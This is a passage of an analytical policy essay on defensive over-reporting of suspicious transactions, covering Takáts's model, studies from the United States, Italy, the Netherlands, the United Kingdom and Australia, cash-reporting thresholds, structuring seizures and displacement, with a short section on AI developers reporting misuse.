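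The collapse in the example is sudden because the signal has only two values. Real suspicion comes in degrees, so a rising fine would probably lower a bank's threshold for reporting gradually, and the average report would get worse without becoming worthless.

### Takáts's evidence from the United States

Takáts predicts that, beyond some point, higher fines lead to more reports and fewer prosecutions, and finds this pattern in US data from 1996 to 2004. Fines and restitution for money laundering rose six-fold between 1996 and 2001. FinCEN's penalties for neglecting suspicious activity reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks grew by about 20,000 a year before 2001 and by about 45,000 a year afterwards. Federal prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined, although the estimated amount of laundering stayed roughly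 constant.

This is weak evidence for the model. It covers one country for less than a decade, with no comparison group. The timing also fits the model poorly, because FinCEN began to levy these penalties three years after prosecutions peaked, and the earlier six-fold rise includes payments by individuals as well as firms. After 2001, federal investigators may have moved from laundering to terrorism, which would have reduced prosecutions however good the reports were. The prosecution figures also count only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence, so they would omit a drug trafficker convicted of trafficking with the help of a bank's report.

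The claim that banks were reporting defensively has better support. Takáts quotes a 2005 publication in which FinCEN worried that banks thought it safer to "file more reports, regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious." Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2025) noted in *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?* that compliance officers at several banks talk about "cover-my-ass reports".

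It is much less clear that the police lost information as a result. The IRS still uses banks' filings heavily, so the United States has probably not reached the extreme case in which reports are worthless.

### Tests in Italy and across Europe

The best test of whether pressure makes banks' reports worse is a Bank of Italy study. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) covers 736 Italian banks in 2012 and 2013, of which 325 had an on-site inspection. It compares the change in reporting at inspected banks with the change at similar uninspected banks. Inspected banks went on to file about 18% more reports. The increase came mainly from banks that supervisors took action against, with measures ranging from a letter of reprimand to a fine.

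The extra reports were not junk, judging by the risk ratings that Italy's financial intelligence unit gives each report. High-rated and low-rated reports rose by similar amounts, and the share with a high rating did not change significantly. In the journal version, *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks’ reporting of suspicious transactions*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2024) also used data on what investigators did with the reports and found that the increase included reports relevant to investigators.

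Inspectors do not choose banks at random, but this is far stronger evidence than a comparison of American trends. It counts against the cruder belief, often attached to the model, that any pressure on banks just produces more paperwork. It does not refute the model itself, because Takáts also expects pressure to help at first, and Italian banks may have been well below the point where fines do harm.

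One detail of the Italian study fits Takáts's model better. Banks in Italy also rate their own reports for risk. After an inspection, the share they rated as high-risk rose by about 7 percentage points, while the unit's ratings showed no clear change. Gara and colleagues leave open whether the banks sincerely believed they were finding riskier transfers or wanted to look diligent. In the second case, asking banks to attach a risk score to each report would do little to solve the communication problem in Takáts's model, because frightened banks would inflate the scores too.

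dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, came to a gloomier view of Italy in 2009–2012, just after the country began asking banks to rely more on their own judgement of risk and less on standard criteria. Reports grew faster than banking activity. The financial intelligence unit dismissed 7.5% of the laundering reports it analysed in 2008 and 20.7% in 2009, which the researchers interpret as crying wolf. By 2011, the figure had fallen to 4%. They credit new software at the unit and a rise in its staff from 97 to 121.

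That explanation is not very convincing. New software can help the unit process reports faster, but it does not make banks' reports more accurate. If dismissals fell to 4% while banks were supposedly still lowering their standards, the dismissal rate is probably a poor measure of false reports. The researchers' measure of banks' standards is also partly based on the number of reports, so it is not independent evidence that standards fell. Their backlog figures are more persuasive. In 2011, the unit analysed 37% fewer reports than financial firms sent it, and a year later the gap was 7.5%. The unit did face a flood of reports, and extra capacity seems to have dealt with much of it without any change to fines.

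Jensen and colleagues studied reports and convictions across the European Union. Between 2006 and 2014, the number of reports per person rose by almost 240% in the average member state. More reports were associated with more convictions, with diminishing returns, but the association was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for lasting differences between countries and a shared trend over time.

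One would expect this if the extra reports were mostly defensive, but also if police could pursue only a fixed number of cases, however good the reports were. The data are also sparse, with a median of about one laundering conviction a year per 300,000 people, so a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected. Jensen and colleagues cite earlier work in which Dutch convictions rose while reports fell, which suggests that the number of reports matters less than how a country uses them.

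### Lower fines, or a fee for each report

Takáts's simplest remedy is to lower the fines. A milder version is a safe harbour, in which supervisors promise a bank with a good reporting record that they will not fine it for some period.

Nobody knows whether fines in a given country are too high or too low. Takáts argues that a government unsure of the right level should prefer lower fines, since too small a fine wastes less than too large a one. But this argument depends on the extreme case in which over-reporting makes reports worthless. If high fines only make reports somewhat worse, while low fines lead banks to stop looking for suspicious activity, a fine that is too high is safer than one that is too low.

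Lower fines may also benefit dishonest or negligent banks. Takáts treats banks as honest informants, but TD Bank was not one. A regulator could try to punish banks severely for failing to monitor and lightly for mistaken judgements. The FFIEC manual tends towards this approach, and accepts that no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction. Takáts anticipated this and argued that, in practice, a bank's processes are judged by whether they caught the cases that look suspicious in hindsight. If supervisors can assess effort directly, smaller fines should be enough, and Gara and colleagues describe a rival model with that result.

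Takáts's other remedy is to charge banks a fee for each report. The argument is that every report makes all the others less useful, and the bank that files it does not bear this harm. In the invented example with the $10 million fine, a fee of $625 would raise the cost of a report to $1,125. This is slightly more than the $1,121 it costs the bank to stay silent after a low signal, so the bank would stop reporting those transfers. It would still report transfers with high signals, because staying silent about those costs about $83,000.

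Charging banks to report suspicious customers seems perverse, and banks would presumably strongly oppose it. Takáts suggests returning the money to the industry. The refund would have to depend on something like a bank's size, because a refund for each report would cancel the fee. A fee would also give banks another reason to drop customers who generate reports. It would discourage reports based on weak suspicion, some of which prove important when investigators search the archive years later. To set the fee correctly, the government would need to know how suspicious banks are of the customers they report, which it can't learn from the reports.

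If each report really takes American banks 21 hours, that time may already act something like a fee. Making reports quicker to write could then lead banks to file more bad ones.

In *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate*, Ni, Zheng and Birge (2026) propose rewarding accuracy instead. They model banks that pool their estimates of risk. Each bank bears the cost of flagging its own customers, but all the banks share the benefit, so they report too little. Under the proposal, a bank's estimates imply a probability that each transfer is illicit. The bank later earns credit under a scoring rule that pays the most, on average, for honest probabilities. In simulations, welfare reached 54% of the best possible level with no sharing, 56% with compulsory sharing but no scoring rule, and 87% with the rule.

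Such a rule should also discourage over-reporting, because a bank that called every transfer suspicious would score badly. But nobody can calculate a score without knowing which transfers really were laundering, and for most suspicious activity reports, nobody ever establishes this.

### An AI developer in place of the bank

An AI developer whose software both detects and reports misuse pays almost nothing per report. If a report costs five cents, and the chance of discovery and the penalty are still 10% and $1 million as in the example, the developer would report anything with more than a one in two million chance of being real. Amazon's 1.1 million reports from AI training data give some idea of the possible volume. Referring a threatening user to the police costs much more than five cents as long as a person reads the conversation first, because the developer has to pay for the reviewer's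 time.

Automated monitoring is cheap too, and Takáts's condition depends on the ratio of monitoring costs to reporting costs. With the signal in the example, a suitable penalty exists only if monitoring costs less than about eight times as much as reporting. If a report costs five cents and a proper check costs more than 40 cents, no penalty will make the developer both check carefully and report selectively. A human reviewer's check would almost certainly cost more than that.

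A developer that misses an attacker has more reason to fear lawsuits and bad publicity than regulatory fines. Lawsuits and bad publicity work like *F* in the model because they follow a missed case, but no government sets their size. A regulator worried about over-reporting can lower a fine, but reducing the damages a court may award to a victim's family would probably take a new law. A missed attack is also harder to hide than missed laundering. If a user kills someone, the police may well search the user's devices and find the conversations, so the chance of discovery could be far above 10%.

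Bad publicity can also follow a mistaken referral, however. A chatbot user who gets a visit from armed police may well guess that the developer called them. If stories like this drive users away, the lost revenue acts like Takáts's fee, except that it applies only to mistaken referrals. That loss may be too small to prevent excessive reporting. Suppose a missed attack is certain to become public and costs the developer $100 million, while each mistaken referral costs it $50,000. The developer would still expect to save money by referring a user who was 99.9% likely to be harmless.

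Takáts assumes that the recipient cannot see what the firm saw, which fits AI developers badly. A developer can send the police the conversation itself, though this reduces the user's privacy, and a detective can then judge how serious it is. A flood of referrals would therefore not destroy the information in them, but someone would still have to read them. If each conversation takes ten minutes, a police force that receives 1,000 referrals a day needs about 20 people to read them full time.

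## Filtering reports in the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Australia

Firms send in far more reports than detectives can read, so someone has to sort them first. In the Netherlands, the financial intelligence unit does this. Banks and other firms report transactions that are merely "unusual", and the unit decides which are suspicious enough to pass to investigators. In the 2000s this system seemed to have avoided the defensive reporting seen in the United States, but the unit now receives about three million reports a year.

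### How the Dutch filter works

FEC's *OT/VT-narratief* (2024), an official account of the reporting system, explains that Dutch lawmakers chose the word "unusual" over "suspicious" because they considered suspicion a judgement for the police and did not want a bank to label its own customer a criminal in advance. According to a summary by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, a minister later added that a low threshold spares firms the work of investigating.

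Firms in the Netherlands report on two kinds of grounds. Objective indicators are fixed thresholds, such as a credit card payment above €15,000. The subjective indicator applies when a firm suspects money laundering or a related crime, and the firm has to explain why. In 2024, according to FIU-the Netherlands' *Annual review 2024* (2025), 49% of reports were subjective, but they accounted for 86% of the transactions the unit judged suspicious. A subjective report was about six times as likely as an objective one to reach investigators. The unit still finds objective reports useful as background, for example to see what a suspect has been buying.

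The unit can also see information the bank can't. It can compare a report with police files, tax records, company registers and social security data, so it may notice that someone who bought expensive jewellery has almost no declared income. This makes it a much better second check than another bank employee looking at the same payment. But it also reduces privacy, since someone who did nothing more than make an odd payment may have their records searched without knowing it.

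### The fall in reports after 2005

Unger and van Waarden (2009) made the best-known case for the Dutch approach in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, which compares the Netherlands with the United States. Both countries had moved from fixed reporting rules towards firms' own judgement. In the United States, reports from banks and similar institutions roughly quadrupled between 2000 and 2007. The Netherlands made its main change in 2005, when it introduced the subjective indicator and raised one of the thresholds for banks from €10,000 to €15,000. Dutch reports, excluding those from money transfer companies, then fell from 50,631 in 2005 to 25,093 in 2007.

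The reports also seemed good. In 2007, the unit judged 21% of all reports and 48% of bank reports suspicious. Convictions for money laundering rose from 113 in 2004 to 427 in 2007.

Unger and van Waarden's explanation is that Dutch firms had little to fear. The maximum fine for failing to report was €150,000, and in three quarters of the cases that reached prosecutors, the firm paid between €175 and €11,250. American authorities were fining banks tens of millions of dollars, including $80 million for the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. Dutch officials had also worked out the new indicators with the banks' trade associations, and Dutch inspectors generally preferred advising firms to punishing them. On this account, Takáts was right that lower fines prevent over-reporting, but a country with a harsh legal culture may find it hard to lower them.

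The evidence is weaker than it looks. The total number of reports rose to 214,040 in 2007 because money transfer companies filed 88% of them. Leaving these out is reasonable, since two large transfer companies had only just come under the reporting duty, but the unit still had to handle their reports. Raising a threshold from €10,000 to €15,000 would also reduce reports in any legal culture.

The conviction figures are also weak evidence of the quality of reports. The Netherlands made laundering a separate offence only in 2001, so one would expect convictions to rise steeply over the next few years whatever the banks did. The 21% and 48% describe a single year, with no earlier figures for comparison. Banks do seem to have reported less after 2005, but it is much less certain that their reports got better.

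### From 214,000 reports to three million

The low numbers did not last. The figures for 2025 come from FIU-the Netherlands' *2025 Annual review* (2026).

| Netherlands | 2007 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of unusual transactions | 214,040 | 3,484,373 | over 3 million |
| Of these, from banks | 5,900 | 534,103 | about 630,000 |
| Transactions the unit judged suspicious | 45,656 | 118,408 | 92,043 |
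| Suspicious transactions per 100 reports | 21 | 3.4 | about 3 |

Much of the rise in banks' reports followed a change in enforcement. Dutch prosecutors reached large settlements with several banks in 2018 and 2021. ING paid €775 million, about 5,000 times the maximum fine that Unger and van Waarden described. The central bank, which supervises Dutch banks, also made banks that broke the rules complete long repair programmes. According to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Executive summary* (2026), banks' reports more than doubled between 2020 and 2024, partly because of these programmes. The central bank accepts that it helped make banks risk-averse.

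This supports only part of Unger and van Waarden's explanation. Banks reported little until penalties became large and then reported a lot, as one would expect if fear drives reporting. But Unger and van Waarden thought countries change their legal systems very slowly, whereas Dutch enforcement became much harsher within about a decade. A government that hopes to rely on a forgiving regulator should probably not assume the regulator will stay forgiving after a scandal.

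Fear does not explain all of the increase. Payment companies, which handle online purchases for shops, sent 1.4 million reports in 2024, mainly because they were processing more transactions. In over 70% of these reports, neither the payer nor the recipient had a direct link to the Netherlands. When a German customer buys from an Italian shop that uses a Dutch payment company, that company has to report anything unusual to the Dutch unit, which then passes the information to Germany and Italy.

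Supervisors can also cause a flood with one instruction. Credit card companies filed 10,771 reports in 2023. The central bank then told them to report all forms of fraud, including past cases where necessary, and they filed 421,189 in 2024. A few years earlier, firms had to report transactions just because they involved countries on a European Union blacklist. Couvée reported in *Dutch FIU Overwhelmed by Blanket Reporting of Funds Tied to High-Risk Nations* that this rule produced roughly 358,000 extra reports in a year, of which fewer than 1% contained possible evidence of crime. These reports were not defensive in the usual sense, because the firms had no choice. Better incentives for banks would not have reduced them, and the remedy was to scrap the rule.

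Some changes in the number of reports only reflect how banks count them. If a criminal defrauds a victim through 100 payments of €1,000, one bank may file a single report and another may file 100. One large Dutch bank switched from separate to combined reports in 2024, and its total fell from 500,000 to 220,000. Judged by volume, the system would have seemed to improve dramatically, though the unit was receiving roughly the same information.

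The fall from 21 suspicious transactions per hundred reports to about 3 is also hard to interpret. Reports may have become worse, or the unit may only have time to examine a smaller share of them. The Court of Audit found that the unit does not know which reports it has dealt with, so nobody can calculate what share of the reports it examined were suspicious.

Most of what passes the filter concerns people the authorities already know about. In 2025, the unit sent investigators 15,068 case files, of which 12,143 came from matching reports against registered suspects. The unit's own investigations, which might find a criminal nobody was looking for, produced 2,537. The matched files can be valuable, for instance by revealing an account that investigators had missed. But they serve the same archive function that American investigators value, which doesn't require anyone to judge each report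 as it arrives.

### Reports that nobody marks

Eight Dutch banks employed the equivalent of about 13,000 full-time staff to combat money laundering in 2024, while the financial intelligence unit had 64 people. If those 64 had spent all their time reading reports, each would have had to read about 250 every working day, or roughly one every two minutes. The minister hoped that a low reporting threshold would spare firms from investigating, but banks do their own investigation before they report.

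More readers would help, and so would better reports. The Court of Audit examined a sample of 1,015 bank reports from 2023, described in the full Dutch text of its audit, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Gevolgen groot, opbrengsten onbekend*. The auditors scored the reports that did not concern fraud on a scale from 1 to 6, checking for example whether a reader could tell who was involved, why the bank had looked into the transaction and why it had reported it. Of five larger banks, three averaged 4.8 or 4.9, and the other two averaged 3.8 and 2.7.

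All five banks work under the same law and supervisor, so a bank can evidently write good reports under the present rules. The weaker banks seem to lack someone to tell them that their reports are poor. The unit checks only whether a report meets the legal minimum, and the central bank does not assess the quality of reports when it supervises banks.

The auditors also found that banks sometimes filed an unusually large number of reports in a short time, often on one day. During one such peak at a large bank, the quality of reports dropped considerably, mainly because employees used standard phrases without explaining the particular case. The auditors made up an example in which a bank reports that it has ended its relationship with a customer because of unacceptable risks and unproven sources of funds. A detective could not learn from this what specifically had worried the bank.

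Some of these peaks appear to result from deadlines in the repair programmes, such as a promise to the central bank to finish a task by the end of the quarter. Such peaks are better evidence of defensive reporting than the total number of reports, because the bank wrote more useful reports in other weeks but during a peak apparently filed them mostly to satisfy its supervisor.

This also burdens customers. In a news summary of the same audit, the Netherlands Court of Audit (2026) reports that 61.8% of the reports it examined concerned someone with a foreign-sounding surname, far more than such people's share of the population. The auditors could not explain the difference and did not conclude that it proved discrimination. Some of it may come from lists of high-risk countries that banks have to use. But mosques told the auditors that banks often questioned them about ordinary domestic payments,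 a problem that Catholic and Protestant churches did not have. Without knowing which reports were correct, nobody can tell whether the extra scrutiny catches more criminals.

The Dutch filter will change in July 2027, when new European Union rules require firms to report suspicious transactions instead of unusual ones. De Nederlandsche Bank (2024), the central bank, noted in the minutes of a supervisors' meeting that the rules leave little room for national differences. The change may end many of the automatic reports, which made up 60% of all reports in 2025. But it also returns more of the judgement to firms, which have the most to lose from wrongly clearing a customer.

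### Banks that tried to monitor together

Dutch banks also tried to improve the first check. A launderer who spreads money across five banks may look harmless to each of them. In July 2020, five banks set up a joint company to look for patterns across their combined payments (Siegers, 2024, *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands*). According to Privacy-Web, the company monitored only business customers and replaced names with codes.

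Suppose a cleaning firm with three employees receives €40,000 a month at each of the five banks. Any one bank might accept that as ordinary turnover, but joint monitoring would show a total of €200,000 a month, which would be hard to explain. Joint monitoring could also clear honest customers, for example when a large unexplained deposit turns out to be a transfer from the customer's own account at another bank. So it could, in principle, reduce both false negatives and false positives.

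In July 2024, the banks decided that TMNL's model was incompatible with the new European rules and began to wind the company down, as O'Donoghue (2024) reported in *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*. Privacy was a serious objection, since the system analysed the payments of huge numbers of businesses that were not suspected of anything. The finance minister, Eelco Heinen, said in 2025 that the government wanted to look again at shared monitoring, according to DutchNews' *Banks urged to focus money laundering checks on high risk cases* (2026).

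### Asking for consent in the United Kingdom

British law gives firms an unusually strong reason to report. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, anyone who deals with money they suspect comes from crime may be committing a laundering offence, which carries up to 14 years in prison. A firm can protect itself by reporting its suspicion to the National Crime Agency and asking for consent to proceed. If the agency doesn't respond within seven working days, the firm is treated as having consent. If the agency refuses, the firm must wait up to another 31 days, which a court can extend, while investigators decide whether to try to freeze the money.

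Suppose a solicitor is about to complete a house purchase and learns that the buyer, a builder, may have failed to declare some cash jobs. The solicitor doubts that any detective will care. But English courts require little more than a realistic possibility for suspicion, and part of the deposit might be unpaid tax. The worst likely result of asking for consent is a delayed purchase, while a solicitor who says nothing and turns out to have handled criminal money could go to prison.

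Filing a report protects an American bank from a lawsuit by its customer, but it gives the British solicitor a defence against prosecution for the transaction itself, which is worth far more. In Takáts's terms, the consent rule works like a very large fine for not reporting. It also imposes a deadline on the agency, whose staff must deal with the builder's deposit within seven working days even if a more important report has no deadline.

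Unlike most reports in the Dutch and American systems, a consent request reaches police before the money leaves, which gives them time to stop the payment. Police who learn about a fraud three weeks later may find an empty account. This early warning is the main argument for keeping the consent rule despite the reports it encourages.

Unger and van Waarden cite studies from 1994 and 2003 that had already found over-reporting in Britain. In 2019, the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, published its analysis of a sample of reports. A sizeable minority did not give grounds that met even the low legal test for suspicion, and many others were poorly explained. The low test therefore did not fully account for the over-reporting, since some firms were reporting more than the law required.

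The commission nonetheless recommended keeping both the test and the consent rule, with official guidance on what counts as suspicion and a better standard form. These remedies help firms that are confused about the law, but do less for firms that understand it and still want the protection. Reports to the National Crime Agency rose from about 460,000 in the year to March 2018 to about 900,000 four years later. Parliament has since let firms make some small payments without asking for consent, which removes a reason to file and seems more likely to reduce the number of reports.

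### Starting with the investigators' question

Through the Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce, which the United Kingdom set up in 2015, police and other agencies bring live investigations to a group of large banks instead of waiting for the banks to report first. The banks search their own records for the people and companies involved, and can then report what they find, knowing that investigators want it.

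Reports of this kind are more useful partly because the base rate is much higher. Suppose a bank's software catches 80% of the accounts used for laundering and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. If one account in a thousand is used for laundering, about 4% of the flags are correct. Now suppose the police name associates of a known gang, and the bank runs the same software only on their accounts. If one in twenty of those accounts is used for laundering, about 68% of the flags are correct.

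Like FinCEN's requests to American banks, this works only once investigators have a suspect, so it will miss launderers with no link to one. Banks also do this work on top of their ordinary duty to report. The search will sometimes turn up innocent people because they share an address with a suspect or once sold one a car.

Australia has a similar partnership, the Fintel Alliance, which began in 2017. AUSTRAC, which runs it, is both the country's financial intelligence unit and its anti-money-laundering regulator. Bank employees and government analysts work together on particular kinds of crime. AUSTRAC (2026) describes a new Collaborative Analytics Hub, which began with money laundering that involves cash, identified a suspicious network and made referrals to the police. *AUSTRAC uncovers coordinated mortgage fraud, FBAA calls for industry unity* (Martin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that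 the alliance had found coordinated mortgage fraud across major lenders, with suspect loans worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

These results suggest that the partnership can find schemes that a single bank would struggle to detect. But the agency chose to announce these successes, so they give little indication of how often a joint project finds nothing or leads investigators to the wrong people.

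AUSTRAC also gives banks priorities. It asked them to look closely at payments and cash deposits linked to tobacco shops, which criminals can use to sell illicit tobacco and launder the profits. AUSTRAC gave the banks a reference code to put in these reports, which takes little effort and partly solves the problem of useful reports getting lost among thousands of others. AUSTRAC says that many banks filed more reports as a result, and that some closed the accounts of customers whose risks they could not manage. Shared priorities can therefore make reports easier to use without reducing their number, but they may also lead banks to close the accounts of honest tobacconists.

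### Reports written by AI in Australia

According to The Decoder's *Australia's financial regulator warns banks against flooding it*, AUSTRAC officials met several banks in late 2025 to urge more careful use of language models in writing suspicious matter reports, the Australian name for suspicious activity reports. AUSTRAC also reportedly reprimanded one major bank in private. Katie Miller, its deputy chief executive, did not want banks to flood the agency with poor reports just to avoid penalties. "The more data you've got, there's a problem of noise," she said.

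This was more a warning about what might happen than evidence that it already had, and Miller also said that banks were leaning towards fewer and better reports. But if the work of writing a report discourages unnecessary reports, as Takáts's fee would, a language model that writes one in seconds removes most of that deterrent.

AI could also make bad reports harder to recognise. The Dutch auditors could spot careless reports because employees had pasted in standard phrases. A language model can easily replace those phrases with the customer's name, the payment dates and a fluent explanation of why the payments might be suspicious. Such a report could pass all the auditors' checks even if nobody at the bank believed the customer had done anything wrong. Dutch banks have reason to be tempted to produce reports this way, since the largest expect to cut about 2,600 anti-money-laundering jobs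 as they hand routine work to AI.

AUSTRAC has since taken up the broader problem of useless reports. Its *Cost to small business* (2026), a briefing from February 2026, records that its chief executive had written to ministers offering to reduce the "volume of reports that contribute little to overall intelligence outcomes." AUSTRAC both regulates banks and receives their reports, so it has to read whatever they send out of fear of its inspectors. This puts it in a better position to reduce useless reports than the Dutch authorities, because the Dutch central bank can press banks to report more and leave the financial intelligence unit to deal with the result.

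But AUSTRAC also wants more reports from some firms. In 2025, 98% of wealth management businesses filed none, and AUSTRAC told the sector that serious crime might be going undetected. In a speech to non-bank lenders, AUSTRAC's chief executive treated a 12% rise in their reports as a sign of progress. Both demands can be reasonable, because a country can have too many reports about one kind of customer and too few about another. But a compliance officer may take more notice of public criticism for reporting too little than of private meetings about the careful use of AI.

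## How people adapt to known monitoring rules

Bank customers, including a few criminals, also respond to reporting rules. The clearest example is the American rule that banks must file a currency transaction report on cash transactions above $10,000, because the threshold is a single, public number. According to FinCEN, banks, casinos and other firms filed 21.5 million of these reports in fiscal 2025, more than four times the number of suspicious activity reports.

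A currency transaction report is not an accusation, and most customers probably never notice any effect from one. But a drug dealer with $27,000 in cash would presumably rather stay out of a database that police can search, and might deposit $9,000 on each of three days. Splitting a transaction to stay below a reporting threshold is called structuring.

### How avoiding a report became a crime

The Treasury first tried making banks add up each customer's cash transactions over a business day, which they have had to do since 1987, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). A drug dealer can therefore no longer avoid a report by splitting cash among three branches in one afternoon. But the Treasury could not extend the period much further, because almost every shop eventually takes in more than $10,000 and would be reported.

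Congress also made structuring itself a crime. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) repeats the definition, which covers cash transactions "in any amount, at one or more financial institutions, on one or more days" if the purpose is to evade a report. According to TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury inspector general who oversees the IRS, the government must show that someone structured transactions, knew that banks report cash above $10,000, and meant to avoid such a report. In 1994, the Supreme Court ruled that the government also had to prove the person knew structuring was illegal. Congress responded by deleting "willfully" from the statute. The money doesn't have to come from crime, so a florist who splits a deposit of her shop's earnings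 because she dislikes the government knowing her business can commit a federal crime.

Many law enforcement officials told GAO that criminals know about the cash rule and change their behaviour to avoid it, which makes them easier to catch in other ways. A bank that suspects structuring has to file a suspicious activity report explaining what looked odd. The cash rule might therefore be useful even if nobody read currency transaction reports, because it would push launderers into a pattern that banks can recognise.

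Honest people produce the same pattern. Suppose a town has 1,000 cash businesses. Five launder money and split their deposits to stay under $10,000, while 100 honest ones happen to take in between $8,000 and $10,000 a day and bank it every evening. Software that flags repeated deposits just under the threshold will flag 105 businesses, and fewer than 5% of them will be launderers. The honest businesses are flagged only because their usual deposits fall just below the threshold. If the threshold were $30,000, the software wouldn't flag a daily deposit of $9,500.

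The rule also leads people who had nothing to hide to behave suspiciously. Many bank and credit union representatives told GAO that some customers cancel a large transaction or break it up when a teller starts asking for personal details. The bank may then have to report them for suspected structuring, which gives the government more information about them than the form they were trying to avoid.

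### Seizures from shopkeepers

The IRS could also seize money that it had probable cause to believe someone had structured, and it usually based these seizures on the deposit pattern alone. TIGTA drew a random sample of investigations from fiscal 2012 to 2014 in which structuring was the main ground for a civil seizure, and it could establish where the money came from in 278 of them. In 252 of those, or 91%, it found no evidence of an illegal source or of any illegal activity besides the structuring. The IRS identified tax violations in 21 of the 252. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million, an average of about $74,000 per case.

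Most of the owners ran businesses such as restaurants, petrol stations and shops. Agents generally interviewed them after the seizure, often on the same day and before the owners knew their money was gone. In 54 investigations the owner gave a realistic explanation, and in 43 of these TIGTA found no sign that the agents had considered it. Only one owner in the 252 cases pursued the matter to a judge's decision, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline.

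The 91% figure does not mean that 91% of suspected structurers are innocent. If agents had found drugs, they might well have seized the money on other grounds, and the case would not have been in the sample. Agents who settled a case quickly also had little reason to look for a hidden crime, and TIGTA thought some deposit patterns might point to tax avoidance. Some of the shopkeepers no doubt split their deposits on purpose and so were guilty of structuring. The alerts about them were correct in that sense, but were false positives if the aim was to find launderers.

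State, local and federal agencies also had a financial interest, because those that helped with a case could ask for up to 80% of the proceeds. By September 2015, they had received $25.3 million of the $57.5 million forfeited in structuring cases since fiscal 2012.

In October 2014, the IRS announced that it would stop seizing legally earned money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances. Investigations with such civil seizures fell from 171 in fiscal 2014 to 22 the next year, though the number had already been declining. The change removed most of the harm to honest owners without altering the cash threshold or the banks' monitoring. Its downside is harder to determine, since some people who now keep their money may have committed other crimes that nobody has discovered.

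Banks kept reporting structuring, recording more than 900,000 structuring activities in suspicious activity reports in every fiscal year from 2019 to 2023, according to GAO. In a September 2025 speech, *Remarks by Under Secretary for Terrorism and Financial Intelligence John K. Hurley*, Hurley criticised banks for "flooding the system with structuring data on businesses they know are legitimate" and said that some then drop those customers. If banks do know the businesses are legitimate, this is defensive reporting in the strict sense, although Hurley gave no figures. FinCEN responded a few weeks later that a deposit near $10,000 isn't enough to require a report, evidently in an attempt to stop the practice.

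### How often police look at cash reports

Financial firms filed about 167 million currency transaction reports between fiscal 2014 and 2023. GAO found that law enforcement agencies opened 5.4% of them through FinCEN's portal. Some large agencies search the data in their own systems instead, so GAO combined both sources for fiscal 2023 and found that agencies consulted less than 3% of the ten years' reports that year. Neither figure is exact, because an investigator can download 5,000 reports in one batch without reading them, or learn what they need from a page of search results without opening a report.

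The data only slightly support the defense that an archive of reports takes years to become useful. Agencies opened 5.7% of reports within three years of filing, and 7.6% of the oldest group within nine years. Currency transaction reports also rarely start investigations. Based on FinCEN's figures for fiscal 2025, they prompted only about 1% of those the IRS criminal division opened.

Investigators nonetheless want to keep them. GAO surveyed all 327 agencies with direct access, and 60% replied. It estimates that 96% of agencies used the reports and 91% considered them important to investigations or prosecutions. But 90% could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64% could have done so about as efficiently.

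The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972, when it was worth about $73,000 in 2023 dollars. Had it kept up with inflation, firms would have filed at least 90% fewer reports in each year since 2014. Even a $20,000 threshold would have removed 65% of the filings in 2023. About three quarters of agencies thought a higher threshold would make it harder for them to fight crime, and roughly half thought a lower one would help. Their concern is reasonable, although one would expect them to want more reports because they don't pay for them. They consulted 2.2% of the reports on amounts under $50,000 and 3.4% of those above, so the smaller ones are only somewhat less useful. GAO's suggestion that FinCEN could raise the threshold without making the reports less valuable seems a little optimistic.

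GAO also suggested exempting more businesses whose reports police seldom open. Police consulted reports involving grocery shops, restaurants and petrol stations less often than average. Banks can already exempt some customers, but representatives of large and regional banks said they rarely do, because an exemption takes longer, costs more and carries more compliance risk than filing a report. The same incentive leads banks to file too many suspicious activity reports.

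Two bills in Congress would raise the threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). The House version, *H. R. 1799* (2026), came out of committee in March 2026. FinCEN's proposed reform that spring left the thresholds unchanged, and the House Financial Services Committee (2026) called that omission deeply disappointing in a letter. By July, FinCEN's director was telling lawmakers that the Treasury might act after all (Roland, 2026).

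Raising the threshold to $30,000 would not end structuring, since launderers could split their money into sums just under the new limit. Fewer innocent people would probably be harmed, because far fewer honest shops take in nearly $30,000 a day. But federal investigators told GAO that a higher threshold might make it harder to prove that a suspect knew what the threshold was.

### Moving to a less watched channel

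Launderers can also take their money to a firm that watches less closely, or avoid financial firms altogether, which is called displacement. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN published warnings about cryptocurrency kiosks, Chinese money laundering networks and cash smuggling by Mexican criminal groups. These warnings are consistent with monitoring at banks having pushed money elsewhere, but people smuggled cash long before banks had monitoring software. The size of the effect is unknown because nobody can count unmonitored laundering.

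Displacement can make a monitoring system look better than it is. Suppose 100 launderers use a bank, and new software catches 30 of them. Another 50 move to a money transfer shop that has no such software. The bank now has 20 launderers and could truthfully report an 80% fall, although the number of active launderers has fallen by only 30%. The software may have reduced laundering by more than 30%, since the shop may charge higher fees or be unable to handle large sums. But the bank can't tell from its own figures how many launderers it stopped and how many went elsewhere.

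Regulators can extend reporting rules to cover money that people move to avoid them. *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026) describes an order that requires certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000. These businesses, which include money transfer and currency exchange firms, seem a reasonable choice. According to GAO, police consulted nearly 10% of such firms' recent currency reports in fiscal 2023, compared with under 3% for banks and credit unions. But a $1,000 threshold will cover many people sending wages home to their families, and launderers may move to firms outside the order.

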